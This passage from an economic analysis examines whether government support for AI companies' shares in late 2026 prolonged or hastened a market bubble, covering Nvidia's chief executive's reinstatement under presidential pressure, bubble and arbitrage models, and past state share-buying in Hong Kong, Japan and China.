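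The pattern of losses mostly supports the explanation that investors feared limits on building. If they had instead given up on a rescue, the firms most likely to need one should have fallen most. CoreWeave fell about 10% and Nebius 15%, but the memory-chip makers SanDisk and Micron, which were in much less danger of failing, fell 22% and 17%. The day before, while the wider market was rising, the power company Vistra had fallen 14% and Vertiv, which makes equipment for data centres, had fallen 13%. A rescue that kept construction going would have helped these companies too, so their losses do not rule out the possibility that investors had given up on one.

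Intel allows a narrower comparison because the government owns a large stake in it. In August, strategists told Fortune that Democratic wins could bring hearings and threaten the gains in government-backed shares. Intel fell a little over 10% on 5 November, less than the 12.25% fall in the main index of US-listed chip companies, so investors do not seem to have marked it down for losing political protection.

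A lower chance of a rescue could explain the Nasdaq's whole fall only if investors in the example had cut that chance from 50% to about 12%. That is a large change for this election to cause, because the new Congress would not meet until January and Trump would remain president for another two years, with many ways to help the industry. Lower expectations of support probably did affect prices, but the fear that states would block data centres is a simpler explanation for most of the fall.

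### Huang's return to Nvidia

Later that month the president intervened directly in the affairs of Nvidia, the most important AI company. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November after revelations about his private life raised national-security concerns. *It's a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the shares opened more than 14% lower that day before recovering half the loss.

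| Date in 2026 | News | Nvidia | Wider market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | fear of limits on data centres | −9.18% | Nasdaq −5.52% |
| 12 November | Huang resigns | more than 14% down at the opening, then about 7% | |
| 20 November | reports that the SEC is examining Nvidia's accounts | −14.01% | Nasdaq −5.28% |
| 23 November | Huang returns | +31.48% | Nasdaq +6.51% |
| Week to 2 December | Trump claims to have stopped a collapse | about −5% | |

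Nvidia's board rejected Huang's offer to return, then accepted it within days. According to Huamani and Madhani, Trump told CNBC that his intervention had been very important and that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do." His administration had also assured the board that Huang's return posed no security risk. On 23 November, Nvidia gained nearly $1 trillion in value, the largest one-day gain by any company on record, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026).

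This intervention propped up the market, but it cost taxpayers nothing and did not necessarily push the share price above what Nvidia was worth. Huang co-founded the company and is its best salesman. In The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026), Thomas Martin of Globalt Investments called him "uniquely important to Nvidia and to the AI trade". If Martin is right, Huang's return raised Nvidia's expected cash flows, and therefore what the company was worth.

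The size of the gain is consistent with that view. Nvidia lost about $800 billion in market value in the week of his resignation, according to AFP's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026), and regained a similar amount on 23 November. A change in rescue expectations could hardly have caused this gain alone. In the example, going from no chance of a rescue to certainty raises the price from $76 to $88, or 16%, which is half of Nvidia's gain. A larger effect would require a much greater chance of trouble, but Nvidia had just reported strong earnings.

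The share price moves of other chip companies also suggest that Huang himself mattered. Nvidia's rival AMD rose 6.85%, about as much as the Nasdaq. Companies with close ties to Nvidia rose far more, with CoreWeave up 22% and Micron up 19%. If investors had mainly learned that the president would protect AI shares in general, AMD should have gained more. Intel rose 16%, but this is weak evidence because both Nvidia and the government own shares in it.

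Huang's return cannot explain the whole rise, because it did not address the accounting reports that had helped push the shares down 14% on 20 November. Some of the rise was probably an ordinary rebound, since share futures were already pointing to a better day before the news came out, according to the Associated Press' *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026). Investors may also have decided that an administration so attached to Nvidia would treat it gently in future, which would be a milder form of rescue.

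On 1 December Trump said, "We stopped a market collapse with our actions on Nvidia" (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Trump Says He "Stopped A Market Collapse"*). *Trump says he averted 'market collapse' by pressing Nvidia to reinstate Huang* (Casiano and Sorace, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still questioning Huang's ties to an executive at another company, Megaspeed. Nvidia's shares had slipped about 5% over the previous week, but the wider market kept its gains. On 4 December the Nasdaq was 0.4% above its close on the day Huang returned.

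Trump's action clearly lifted prices on 23 November. It is much less certain that he prevented a collapse, because the market might have steadied without him. Christopher Larkin of the broker E*Trade said that only five of the 15 corrections since 1983 had turned into bear markets. Based on that record alone, a forecaster on 20 November would have put the chance of a much deeper fall at about one in three.

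The episode may matter more for whether investors expect help in the future. Trump wrote that the country needed Huang's leadership for the success of both Nvidia and "the American Economy", according to Global Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO with immediate effect* (2026). Investors had already seen him pause most of his new tariffs in April 2025 after the tariffs made share prices fall sharply. Nvidia's shareholders have some reason to expect help again because Trump treats the company's success as the country's and talks of taking a stake in it.

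### Prices fell under a friendly government

The expectation of help did not stop AI shares from falling in the autumn of 2026. The administration supported the industry throughout, yet the Nasdaq fell about 18% from its record on 6 October to 20 November. Nvidia's shares fell 46% in seven weeks, according to 马.

A share can still fall sharply when a rescue is possible but uncertain. If investors become sure that the firm in the example is heading for trouble, and still see an even chance of a rescue, its price falls from $82 to $40. The chance of a rescue keeps the price $20 higher than it would otherwise be, but shareholders still lose about half their money.

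Debt markets also suggest investors did not expect the government to protect everyone. The Straits Times reports that on 5 November the yearly cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record 12.7% of the amount insured. If lenders would recover 40% after a default, that price implies roughly a 21% chance of default each year. The true figure is probably lower, because sellers charge extra for taking the risk. But if lenders had been confident of a public rescue, the insurance would have cost very little. The cost of insuring Intel's debt also reached a record of about 1.5%, even though the government was a large shareholder.

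### Ruling out a bailout in advance

Some campaigners want Democrats to remove any hope of a rescue before investors come to depend on it. On 20 November the Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors the executive branch, renewed its call for the party to reject public funds for the AI industry under any circumstances, in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026). Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, said that the technology industry's wealthy owners, not taxpayers, should pay for any failures. Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) describes Huang's return as the first government bailout of the industry. This uses the word loosely, since the public took on none of Nvidia's losses, but the article warns more broadly that the episode could lead to a real bailout.

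Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, base their case on the 2008 financial crisis, arguing that the Obama administration never recovered from the impression that it had saved the bankers and left ordinary people to look after themselves. Ruling out a bailout early also makes economic sense. If lenders believe the government will not step in, they will fund fewer risky data centres, and a later market fall will do less damage.

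The plan's weakness is that lenders may not believe it. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis themselves write that the AI sector could cause "devastating consequences" if it ran short of cash. Greater damage would make it harder for any government to refuse a rescue, and a party in opposition cannot bind the president or a future Congress. Sanders's alternative, like Hassett's, relies on the industry's richest companies, which may be unable to pay when they are all in trouble.

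A government would be more believable if it promised to protect the economy but not shareholders. It could keep power plants running, support workers who lose their jobs and let useful data centres pass to new owners, while shareholders lose everything, as they did at General Motors. The government could keep this promise without allowing a collapse, so investors would have less reason to expect it to give in. In the formula, this lowers F instead of p.

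A promise to impose losses on shareholders in a rescue would have to cover lenders too. If lenders still expect to be repaid in full, they will keep lending cheaply, and shareholders will benefit until the crisis comes. Imposing losses on lenders is harder, because it would have to be done in the middle of a panic, and the US government was unwilling to do that the day after Lehman failed.

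## Why support can make a bubble last longer

Investors who expect a rescue will pay more today. That expectation can also make an overvalued price last longer, because investors who think a crash is unlikely have less reason to sell. Economists developed most of their models of how bubbles last without AI or public support in mind, but it is easy to see where support would fit.

### A bubble that investors expect to burst

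Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson showed in *Bubbles, Rational Expectations, and Financial Markets* (1982) that investors can sensibly pay for a bubble even if they know it will burst. They only need to earn enough while it lasts to make up for the risk of losing everything they paid for it.

Suppose the bubble part of a share price is B today. It survives the next year with probability s, and otherwise it falls to zero. Investors who require a return of r will hold it only if its average value next year is (1 + r) × B. Since a burst bubble is worth nothing, all of that average has to come from the years in which it survives:

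s × next year's bubble if it survives = (1 + r) × B

The bubble therefore has to grow by a factor of (1 + r)/s in every year it survives. The crash probability, the chance that a bubble that has lasted until this year bursts within the year, is 1 − s, so the bubble lasts 1/(1 − s) years on average.

If investors require 5% and public support cuts the crash probability from 20% to 10%, the bubble's average life doubles and it needs to grow only about half as fast:

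| | 20% crash probability | 10% crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Growth needed in each year of survival | 31% | 17% |
| Average life | 5 years | 10 years |
| Chance of surviving five years | 33% | 59% |
| $100 bubble after five years of survival | $389 | $216 |
| $100 bubble after ten years of survival | $1,517 | $467 |

Support makes a crash less likely in any one year, but the eventual crash may be larger. The supported bubble grows more slowly, which could make the market look healthier, but it reaches $467 by the end of its average life of ten years, compared with $389 for the unsupported bubble at the end of its average five.

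A supported bubble may also be harder to detect. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a study of whether AI is in a bubble, describes statistical tests that search for explosive growth in prices. If a bubble makes up 30% of a share's price and the other 70% grows by 5% a year, the price rises by about 13% in the first year when the crash probability is 20%. If support lowers that probability to 10%, the price rises by about 8.5%, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary good year.

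Investors may overestimate the support. If they believe the crash probability is 10% when it is really 20%, they will accept growth of 17% and lose an average of 7% a year.

Support can also slow a bubble's growth without making it last longer. If the crash probability stays at 20% but a rescue would preserve half of the bubble, investors need the bubble to grow by only 19% in the years it survives, instead of 31%.

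The bubble lasts twice as long in the model because support is assumed, without explanation, to halve the probability of a crash. *Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation*, a survey from the Reserve Bank of Australia, notes that this probability could depend on the bubble's age, its size or economic news. News of public support could be added to that list, but someone would still have to measure its effect.

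### When such a bubble cannot exist

If everyone knew that a bubble would end on 1 January 2030, nobody would pay the inflated price on 31 December 2029. Investors would foresee this, so nobody would pay it on 30 December either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day, back to today. Economists call this backward induction. A bubble of this kind can therefore exist only if nobody knows a date by which it must end.

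A fixed group of traders cannot all plan to profit by selling to one another, even if trading has no end date. In *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, Tirole (1982) argued that price bubbles depend on traders who look only a short way ahead.

New buyers can get around this problem if they keep arriving with enough money. *To Bubble or Not to Bubble* (2025) studies economies in which each generation sells its assets to the next. In these economies, the fundamental value of an asset with a bubble shrinks towards zero as a share of its price, so later buyers pay almost entirely for the chance to resell it.

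Buyers' wealth limits how large a bubble can grow. A $1 trillion bubble that grew by 31% a year for 20 years would reach about $230 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. If the probability of a crash is 20% each year, the bubble has only about a 1% chance of lasting that long. But if investors know that nobody could afford the bubble above a certain size, they will not buy it just below that size, and by backward induction they will not buy it at any smaller size either.

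New supply can also keep a bubble from growing. If investors pay too much for AI shares, existing companies can issue more of them and founders can start new companies.

Blanchard and Watson's equation also fits a bubble of any starting size, so it cannot show how much of OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is a bubble, if any of it is. Real share markets probably never meet all the model's conditions. The model is most useful for showing how investors become willing to hold a slower-growing bubble when a crash is less likely.

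### Why short sellers may not end it

Investors who think a share is overpriced can sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later, for less if they are right. Enough short selling should bring the price down. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains why it may not. The paper starts with a trade that is certain to pay off eventually.

In their example, two identical contracts to deliver German government bonds sell for 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys the London contract, sells the Frankfurt one and deposits 6,500 marks as security. The two prices must meet by the delivery date, so a trader who holds both contracts until then makes 5,000 marks. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the trader has to pay in another 5,000 marks immediately. A trader who cannot find the money must close the position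 at a loss, even though the prices will still meet by the delivery date.

Betting against an AI company's shares is riskier than betting against a futures contract, because there is no delivery date by which the share price must match what the company is worth. Suppose a fund with $40 million of its own money sells short $100 million of shares at $100 each, when they are worth only $60. The fund doubles its money if the price falls to $60, but loses all of it if the price rises to $140 first.

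Most funds also invest other people's money. Their clients may not understand the strategy, so they judge it by its results and withdraw money after losses. The fund is then short of money just when the price is furthest from the company's value and the bet is most attractive.

Government support can hurt short sellers even if it does nothing for the company's long-term value. After President Trump pressed Nvidia to take back Jensen Huang, anyone who had sold short $100 million of its shares at the previous close lost $31 million in one session. Short sellers who buy shares back to limit such losses push the price up further, which traders call a short squeeze. *Is the AI Trade Broken, or Did Hedge Funds Just Get Squeezed?* (Thoelcke, 2026) quotes the Bloomberg strategist Michael Ball, who described an earlier rebound that month as the "pain trade of everyone getting squeezed out of shorts".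 That squeeze happened before Huang resigned, so short squeezes can also happen without government support.

Some well-known sceptics of the AI boom did not yet want to risk betting against it. The Information's *Why Wall Street’s Big, Bad Bears Aren’t Ready to Bet Against AI* reported in September 2026 that they included Steve Eisman, who became famous for his trades during the 2008 financial crisis. The Nasdaq reached its record within weeks of the report.

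### Waiting for others to sell

Informed investors may not burst a bubble even when together they have enough money to do so. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003) modelled a market in which the price keeps rising quickly after growth in the company's value has slowed. Informed investors discover this one after another, without knowing how many others already have. Less informed buyers still believe in the boom and can absorb some selling. The price crashes only when a large enough share of the informed investors have sold.

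An informed investor who sells too early misses part of the rise, and one who waits too long is caught in the crash. It pays to stay in the market as long as

chance of a crash × share of the price lost in a crash < extra growth from staying

For example, if a share's price is rising 1.5% a month faster than a safe investment and the bubble makes up 40% of that price, an investor should hold the share until the chance of a crash in the next month reaches 3.75%. If public support makes a crash less likely, even an investor who is certain the shares are overpriced may keep them.

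A fund manager can do badly either by holding overvalued shares or by avoiding them. Abreu and Brunnermeier illustrate this with the internet bubble. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's Quantum Fund, thought technology shares were overvalued but kept them because he expected the boom to last longer. He resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses, saying, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." The Tiger hedge fund refused to buy such shares and closed because it could not match the returns of funds that did.

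The date of the crash in the model is

start of overvaluation + (time for all informed investors to find out × share who must sell) + time each one waits before selling

Suppose informed investors own $1 trillion of AI shares and find out at a steady rate, over 24 months, that the shares are overpriced. If enthusiastic buyers can absorb $300 billion of sales, 30% of the informed investors must sell to cause a crash. It takes 7.2 months for that many to find out, plus the time each one waits before selling. If the state promises to buy another $200 billion, 50% must sell, and it takes 12 months for that many to find out. The crash comes 4.8 months later even if each investor waits no longer than before to sell.

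The US government's stakes in companies cost about $30 billion in total. Another $30 billion of buying would raise the share by three percentage points and delay the crash by only about three weeks.

Investors would probably change their strategy too. Suppose the price grows 20 percentage points a year faster than a safe investment, and investors initially expect the justified part of the boom to last ten years on average. Under the simplest version of Abreu and Brunnermeier's equations, each investor waits about a week before selling if 30% must sell to burst the bubble, and about three weeks if 50% must. The total delay from the state's promise rises to 5.2 months. The bubble also has more time to grow, so it makes up 19% of the price when it bursts, instead of 12%. If the state absorbs enough sales, informed investors never cause the crash, and the bubble grows until something else ends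 it.

Abreu and Brunnermeier found that a surprise event can lead many investors to sell at once, even if it reveals little about the company, while an event everyone expects makes no difference. If too few investors sell to cause a crash, the sellers learn that the bubble is younger than they feared and buy back in. The failed sell-off strengthens the bubble for a while.

A rescue could make such an attack fail. Investors would then struggle to tell whether the price held because few others thought it was too high or because the government had stepped in. If they wrongly believe the first explanation, they will stay in the market longer than they should.

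### Studying the government instead of the company

Public support may also make investors slower to notice that a share is overpriced. Markus Brunnermeier, Michael Sockin and Wei Xiong (2022) modelled a government that buys and sells shares to steady a market. It trades against investors whose decisions have little to do with what companies are worth, so prices swing less. But its trades affect future returns, which gives professional investors a reason to predict those trades.

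An investor with limited time has to choose what to study. If news about a company usually moves its share price by 10% over a quarter and government trades move it by 4%, the investor should study the company, but if government trades start moving the price by 15%, studying the government makes more sense. When most investors study the government, prices fluctuate less but reflect less information about the companies.

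In *Government Stock Purchase Undermines Price Informativeness*, Dang, Li and Wang (2024) tested this idea on shares that China's government bought during the 2015 market crash. The government disclosed its holdings only after each quarter ended, so the researchers could separate the effect of the buying from the effect of investors learning about it. Among companies whose latest reports showed a government holding that had not changed since, share prices were 2.92% less volatile but carried 13.1% less information about the companies. Fewer analysts covered these companies or visited their sites.

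During the first quarter of buying, before any disclosure, volatility fell by 5.65% and the information in prices did not change significantly, so the harm seems to have come from investors knowing the government owned the shares. Dang and colleagues also found that prices took longer to adjust to earnings news after the disclosures.

The study left out the 300 companies in China's main share index, so the effect may be weaker for a company as closely watched as Nvidia. A less informative price can also be too low as easily as too high.

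In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, the crash comes later if investors are slower to find out that AI shares are overpriced. If 30% of investors must sell to cause a crash, and investors take 36 months to find out instead of 24, the crash is delayed by 3.6 months. If the state's promise to buy also raises the share who must sell to 50%, the time needed for enough investors to find out rises from 7.2 months to 18. This combined delay of 10.8 months is longer than the 8.4 months the two kinds of support would add separately.

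### How support can bring the end forward

Some support makes a bubble less stable. Government loan guarantees for data centres may lead to more being built than customers need. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year to rent 10 million AI chips, or $10,000 per chip. The owner pays $3,000 a year to run each chip and $5,500 towards its debt, which leaves $1,500. If guaranteed loans add another 2.5 million chips and customers' total spending stays the same, the rent falls to $8,000 and the owner loses $500 a year on each chip.

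Lower rents would attract some new customers, so the actual fall might be smaller. The loans would still help Nvidia at first. The same policy could therefore keep chip makers' shares overvalued for longer while making neoclouds' shares fall sooner.

High share prices also encourage companies to sell new shares. In the earlier example, enthusiastic buyers could absorb $300 billion of sales. If AI companies sell them $100 billion of new shares, the buyers have only $200 billion left for shares that informed investors want to sell. The percentage of informed investors who must sell to cause a crash falls from 30% to 20%, and the crash comes 2.4 months sooner. Anthropic's offering alone raised about $81 billion, although some buyers might not otherwise have bought AI shares.

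An offer of help can also reveal that a company needs it. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that a company is in trouble. They think the government would support it in 60% of cases if it were, and in 10% of cases if it were healthy. Once the government announces support, the chance that the company is in trouble is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 40%

Suppose a share is worth $100 when the company is healthy, $20 when it is in trouble without government support and $60 when it is in trouble with support. In this example, the announcement of support lowers the share price from $94.40 to $84. Support makes a troubled company more valuable, but shareholders have learned from the announcement that their company is more likely to be in trouble. A surprise announcement could also prompt informed investors to sell other AI shares at the same time.

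Temporary support creates another danger, because investors may come to believe that the bubble must end by the time the support expires. Nobody should then pay an inflated price just before the expiry date and, by backward induction, nobody should pay one now. A programme meant to steady the market could therefore end the bubble sooner than doing nothing would have.

The effect is milder if investors disagree about when the bubble will end. Suppose the state's promise to buy $200 billion of shares expires nine months after the shares become overvalued. By then, 37.5% of informed investors know they are overvalued. That is too few to cause a crash while the promise lasts, but more than the 30% needed without it. If we ignore the short time these investors wait before selling, the crash comes in the ninth month, three months sooner than with permanent support and 1.8 months later than with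 no support.

### When prices are already too low

A government that stops a fall in prices does not always delay a correction, because panic can push prices below fundamental value. The formal model in Shleifer and Vishny describes this case. In a scaled-up version of one of their examples, an asset is worth $100, but nervous sellers have pushed its price down to $90. Specialist funds have invested all of their $20 in it. The panic then deepens and the price falls to $76. The funds lose 15% and some clients leave, so they have only about $16 left. They have to sell part of their holding, even though anyone who buys at $76 will make 31% when the price recovers to $100.

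If a state fund spends $10 on the asset when the panic deepens, the same equations give a price of $90. The $10 purchase raises the price by almost $14, because the specialist funds avoid losses and keep their clients. The state also makes an 11% profit when the price returns to $100.

But if the asset was worth only $76 all along, the state has overpaid and kept the price $14 too high. The price falls by the same amount in both cases, and the government has to decide while the market is still falling which case it faces.

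Investors disagreed about this in November 2026. Thoelcke thought that the fall in Nvidia's shares by the middle of the month came mostly from investors leaving crowded positions, and pointed out that the company's quarterly revenue had more than doubled to $96 billion. Nishant Kumar, who covers hedge funds for Bloomberg, said that funds with very different strategies had all lost money together. That would fit a panic in which funds sell whatever they can. *The AI Bubble* (Baker, 2026) described the losses as a bubble deflating. The way funds sold cannot settle the disagreement, because forced selling can also bring an overpriced share closer to its value.

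### Do the models fit AI?

Blanchard and Watson's model applies only if investors in AI companies knowingly pay more than the expected cash flows are worth because they plan to resell. Many investors may instead expect enormous profits, in which case the model's calculation of growth and crash probability would not apply. If their forecasts are wrong, public support could still delay a correction, because government orders and cheap loans can hide weak private demand.

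The limits on short selling matter most for private companies such as OpenAI, whose shares sceptics have no practical way to sell short. Sceptics can easily bet against Nvidia, however. On 10 November, traders exchanged more than 827,000 put options on its shares that were due to expire the next day. Buying a put option avoids the risk of ruin, because the buyer can lose only what the option cost. But the option expires, so the buyer has to be right about both whether and when the price will fall.

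Abreu and Brunnermeier's model applies only if many professional investors already believe that AI shares are overpriced and hold them anyway. It is hard to tell what investors believe from their holdings alone. For example, the AI-focused hedge fund Vara lost 33% in October 2026 but was still up for the year, according to Kumar. Its managers may have been knowingly riding a bubble, or they may have thought the shares were worth the price. Private messages or letters to clients would be better evidence of what they believed. Professionals also disagree about whether AI shares are overpriced, while in the model everyone who studies the question eventually reaches the same answer. Abreu and Brunnermeier expected such disagreement to make bubbles last even longer.

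The model of government trading fits small companies best. Trilogy Metals' shares rose about fivefold within days of the news that the government would take a stake, so its investors had good reason to study the government. Nvidia's investors can usually learn more from its sales and its customers' plans than from studying the government. A large government stake in Nvidia, or repeated interventions like the one that brought Huang back, could change that.

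## What happened when governments bought shares to hold up markets

Four large share-buying programs in Asia are old enough to show whether they stopped a panic or postponed a correction. Hong Kong bought shares in an emergency for two weeks in 1998, as did Japan on and off from 1992 and China from the summer of 2015. The Bank of Japan, the country's central bank, bought for 13 years from 2010 to help revive a weak economy.

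### Hong Kong's two weeks

Hong Kong fixes its currency to the US dollar. In August 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, speculators sold Hong Kong dollars, which pushed up local interest rates. They had also sold futures on the Hang Seng share index, which paid them HK$50 per contract for every point the index fell. Higher interest rates usually lower share prices, so the speculators could profit even if the exchange rate held. The index stood at about 6,660 on 13 August, and officials believed the speculators wanted to drive it to 4,000. That fall would have paid HK$13.3 billion on 100,000 contracts.

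The Hong Kong government began buying shares on 14 August, and the index rose 8.5% that day, The Independent reported. Over ten trading days the government spent HK$118 billion on the 33 companies in the index, according to Norman Chan, who later had to sell the shares, in *Asian Financial Crisis* (2019), published by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the territory's central bank. Some analysts thought the government ended up with about a third of the companies' circulating shares. On the last day, 28 August, it made at least three-quarters of the purchases in a record HK$79 billion of trading, but the index still fell 1%. It closed at 7,830, 18% above its level before the buying began.

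The speculators were still in the market in September, when more than 100,000 futures contracts remained open. Chan attributes much of their later retreat to Russia's default on its debts on 17 August. Hedge funds lost heavily, their banks withdrew credit, and the funds had to close bets around the world, including those against Hong Kong. The US Federal Reserve also cut interest rates three times that autumn. By 24 November the Hang Seng had reached 10,852. The government's purchases may have held the market up until the default and the rate cuts took effect, but the purchases alone did not drive the speculators out.

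Milton Friedman, the free-market economist, called the intervention "crazy", according to the South China Morning Post. Webb-site's *Government Stock Market Intervention* (1999) pointed out that the market had been falling for a year because a property and share bubble had burst, and that "manipulation" can be a hostile name for ordinary trading. If the burst bubble fully explained the fall, the government was delaying a correction, but later prices suggest it was not. The index doubled within a year, although the worldwide technology boom helped. In August 2003, after that boom had collapsed, the index was still 64% above its level before the purchases.

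The government then had to sell the shares without causing another fall. In November 1999 it put HK$33.3 billion of them into a new fund that tracked the index, and sold units in the fund to the public. Small investors received bonus units if they kept their units for a year or two, which discouraged them from selling at once.

The government sold another HK$107 billion through what it called a tap, which let traders buy units at the index's average level during the day. If the index averaged 10,000 and closed at 10,100, a trader could exchange the units for shares, sell them and make about 1%. On a day when prices fell, the trade would lose money. The government therefore sold mainly into rising markets without having to time its sales.

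By late 2002 it had received HK$140.4 billion from these sales and HK$24.6 billion in dividends and other income, and it kept HK$51.3 billion of shares as a long-term investment. These add up to HK$216.3 billion, against the HK$118 billion it had spent. HKMA's *The wicked month of August* (2000) gives a higher total for two years earlier of about HK$248 billion, made up of HK$72.5 billion already recouped and about HK$175 billion of shares still held.

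### Japan's price-keeping operations

Japan's main share index, the Nikkei, closed at 14,309 on 18 August 1992, 63% below its peak of December 1989. The government worried mostly about the banks, which owned large blocks of shares in their customers. In a simulation that summer, the Finance Ministry found that some banks would be insolvent if the Nikkei fell below 12,000, and a large number if it fell below 10,000, even before counting any losses on bad loans (Himino, *The Japanese Banking Crisis*, 2021).

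Japan's finance minister asked investors not to take easy profits, and a package later that month included $9 billion of public money for the stock market, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Will Support Debt-Ridden Banks Through US-Style Bailout*. Business Standard's *The Timid Bull* (1996) puts purchases in 1992 much higher, at about $36 billion, and adds that the government told the four biggest brokers not to sell. At the exchange rate of the time, these sums were very roughly 0.5% and 2% of the Tokyo market. The money came from public pensions and post office savings, and traders called the purchases "price-keeping operations".

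Japan's share purchases seemed to work at first. The Independent's *Tokyo stock market bounces back* reported that the Nikkei rose 3,246 points, or 23%, in seven trading days. By August 1993 it was around 21,000. It then fell sharply in the autumn, and in June 1995 it touched 14,600, only 2% above its 1992 low, according to Insurance Day's *All eyes on Japan*.

Futures sales offset part of the government's support for share prices. Trust banks, which manage pension money, bought shares as the government wished. *The economic consequences of the "Price Keeping Operation"*, a 2002 paper from Columbia University, found that some of them also sold index futures because they expected prices to fall further. A trust bank that buys ¥1 billion of shares and sells ¥1 billion of futures gains or loses little when the market moves. But its sale makes the futures cheap relative to shares, so other traders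 buy futures and sell shares, which puts downward pressure on the prices the government is trying to support. The paper concludes that the operation failed.

A higher Nikkei could not make borrowers repay their bank loans. In 1992 officials privately estimated the banks' bad loans at ¥30–50 trillion, while the banks' total capital was about ¥30 trillion. The ministry hoped that several years of the banks' profits and gains on the shares they owned would cover the losses. Holding up share prices therefore gave the banks more time, and some of them kept lending to failing firms. In August 1992 Prime Minister Kiichi Miyazawa suggested using public money to help the banks directly, but he dropped the idea after ministry officials, business leaders and the bankers themselves objected.

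The systemic banking crisis came in November 1997, seven years after commercial land prices peaked. In the nine other banking crises that Himino compares, the crisis came within three years of the peak in property prices. He is more sympathetic to the ministry than most writers. It had studied the crisis of 1927, when a public debate about rescuing the banks set off a run on them, and it feared a repeat. That is a reasonable defence of buying time, but share purchases could help only if land prices recovered in the meantime, and land prices kept falling.

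The purchases had no end date. Park's (2004) study of Japanese pensions found that they continued into the late 1990s and that the state pension fund was still making similar purchases in the early 2000s. The fund planned to buy ¥1.7 trillion of Japanese shares in one year, slightly more than private pension funds were expected to sell. When colleagues suggested leaving the market alone, one senior politician replied, "But as politicians, we cannot allow this." Japan's Cabinet Office records that a new state corporation and the Bank of Japan were buying shares from banks by the end of 2002, ten years after the first operation.

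### China's national team

Chinese share prices more than doubled in the year to June 2015, partly because small investors had borrowed to buy. The Shanghai Composite index then lost about a third of its value in under four weeks. The government halted new share offerings, restricted short selling and lent money to brokers so they could buy shares. In early July it sent state-backed institutions, which investors called the "national team", to buy shares too. On 8 July it banned anyone who owned more than 5% of a company from selling that company's shares for six months.

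Estimates of the amount bought vary widely. Caixin Global's *How a Stock Market Crash Created China's 'National Team'* (2018) mentions at least 200 billion yuan, which would be around 0.4% of the market. *What Are the Costs and Benefits of China's Domestic Stock Market Interventions?*, from SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford University, gives 4.3% of the total value of domestic listed companies. The lower figure probably covers only some of the institutions.

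The index rose 18% between 8 and 23 July, fell 8.5% in a single day the following week, and by late August was 17% below its 8 July level. Even the early rise is hard to interpret because large owners were banned from selling. The ban made the price a poor guide to what the shares were worth, and everyone knew that those owners might sell when it ended.

*The effectiveness of government stock purchase during market crash* (Cheng, Jin and colleagues, 2022) found that companies whose shares the national team bought were less likely to suffer sudden price crashes during the crisis, but that this stabilising effect disappeared afterwards. Their shares also became more expensive to trade and moved more closely with the rest of the market, so the prices held less information about each company. Dang and colleagues also found that prices became steadier but less informative.

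The government chose which companies' shares to buy, so these comparisons cannot fully separate the effect of its purchases from the reasons for them. The gain to the economy is even harder to measure. VoxEU's *Saving China's stock market* compares the loss on the national team's shares with the rise in the value of the rescued companies' shares and debt, using prices from 30 September 2015. The state still owned the shares then, so those prices included whatever support its ownership gave them.

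China published little about what it would do with the shares. BloombergQuint's *When Stocks Crash, China Turns to Its ‘National Team’* (2018) reports that the national team helped the market bottom out in early 2016. But in 2018 the market was among the worst performers in the world, and trading had never returned to its pre-crash level.

### The Bank of Japan's index funds

The Bank of Japan paid about ¥37 trillion between December 2010 and March 2024 for exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold all the shares in an index and trade like a single share. At one point its holdings came to about 7% of the whole market, according to AWStreams' *Market Reacts as Bank of Japan Announces ETF Unwind and Policy Tensions* (2025).

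This programme produced the most convincing studies of how purchases affect prices, because of how the Nikkei index is weighted. Most indexes give the largest companies the most weight, but the Nikkei gives more weight to companies with higher share prices. Suppose one company has 100 million shares at ¥50,000 and another has 10 billion shares at ¥500. Both are worth ¥5 trillion, but the first has 100 times the weight. If the central bank puts ¥101 billion into a fund that holds only these two, ¥100 billion goes to the first company and ¥1 billion to the second. The bank has then bought 2% of the first and 0.02% of the second, for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

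Barbon and Gianinazzi (2019), in *Quantitative Easing and Equity Prices*, used such differences to compare shares the bank bought heavily with shares it bought less. They found that prices rose and stayed higher, and that buying 1% of a company's shares raised its price by about 1%. In the example, the first company's shares would rise 2% and the second's hardly at all. Barbon and Gianinazzi estimated that the whole market rose 0.22% for each trillion yen of purchases.

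At that rate, the full ¥37 trillion of purchases would have raised Japanese share prices by about 8%. Over the same period the Nikkei rose from around 10,000 to around 40,000, according to 东方财富网's *日本“国家队”将加速抛售ETF 年内已卖2440亿日元* (2026). The purchases therefore explain only a small part of the rise, if the estimate holds for the later years. The estimate could be too low because the method compares shares with one another. Investors can easily replace one Japanese company's shares with a similar company's, but they have fewer substitutes for the whole market, so buying across the market may move prices more.

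The bank's timing also mattered. It usually bought at lunchtime, after prices had fallen overnight and in the morning (Hattori and Yoshida, 2022, *The Impact of Bank of Japan’s Exchange-Traded Fund Purchases*). In March 2020 it announced that it would double its yearly purchases. The announcement had only a small and temporary effect, while the purchases had a significant one. Investors may already have expected the announcement, but the result is still a reason not to assume that promising support works as well as buying shares. Katagiri, Shino and Takahashi (2025), in *Bank of Japan's ETF purchase program and equity risk premium*, also found that the purchases had an immediate effect on prices. They add that buying on days when the market fell changed how the shares moved with the market, and therefore the return that investors required for holding them.

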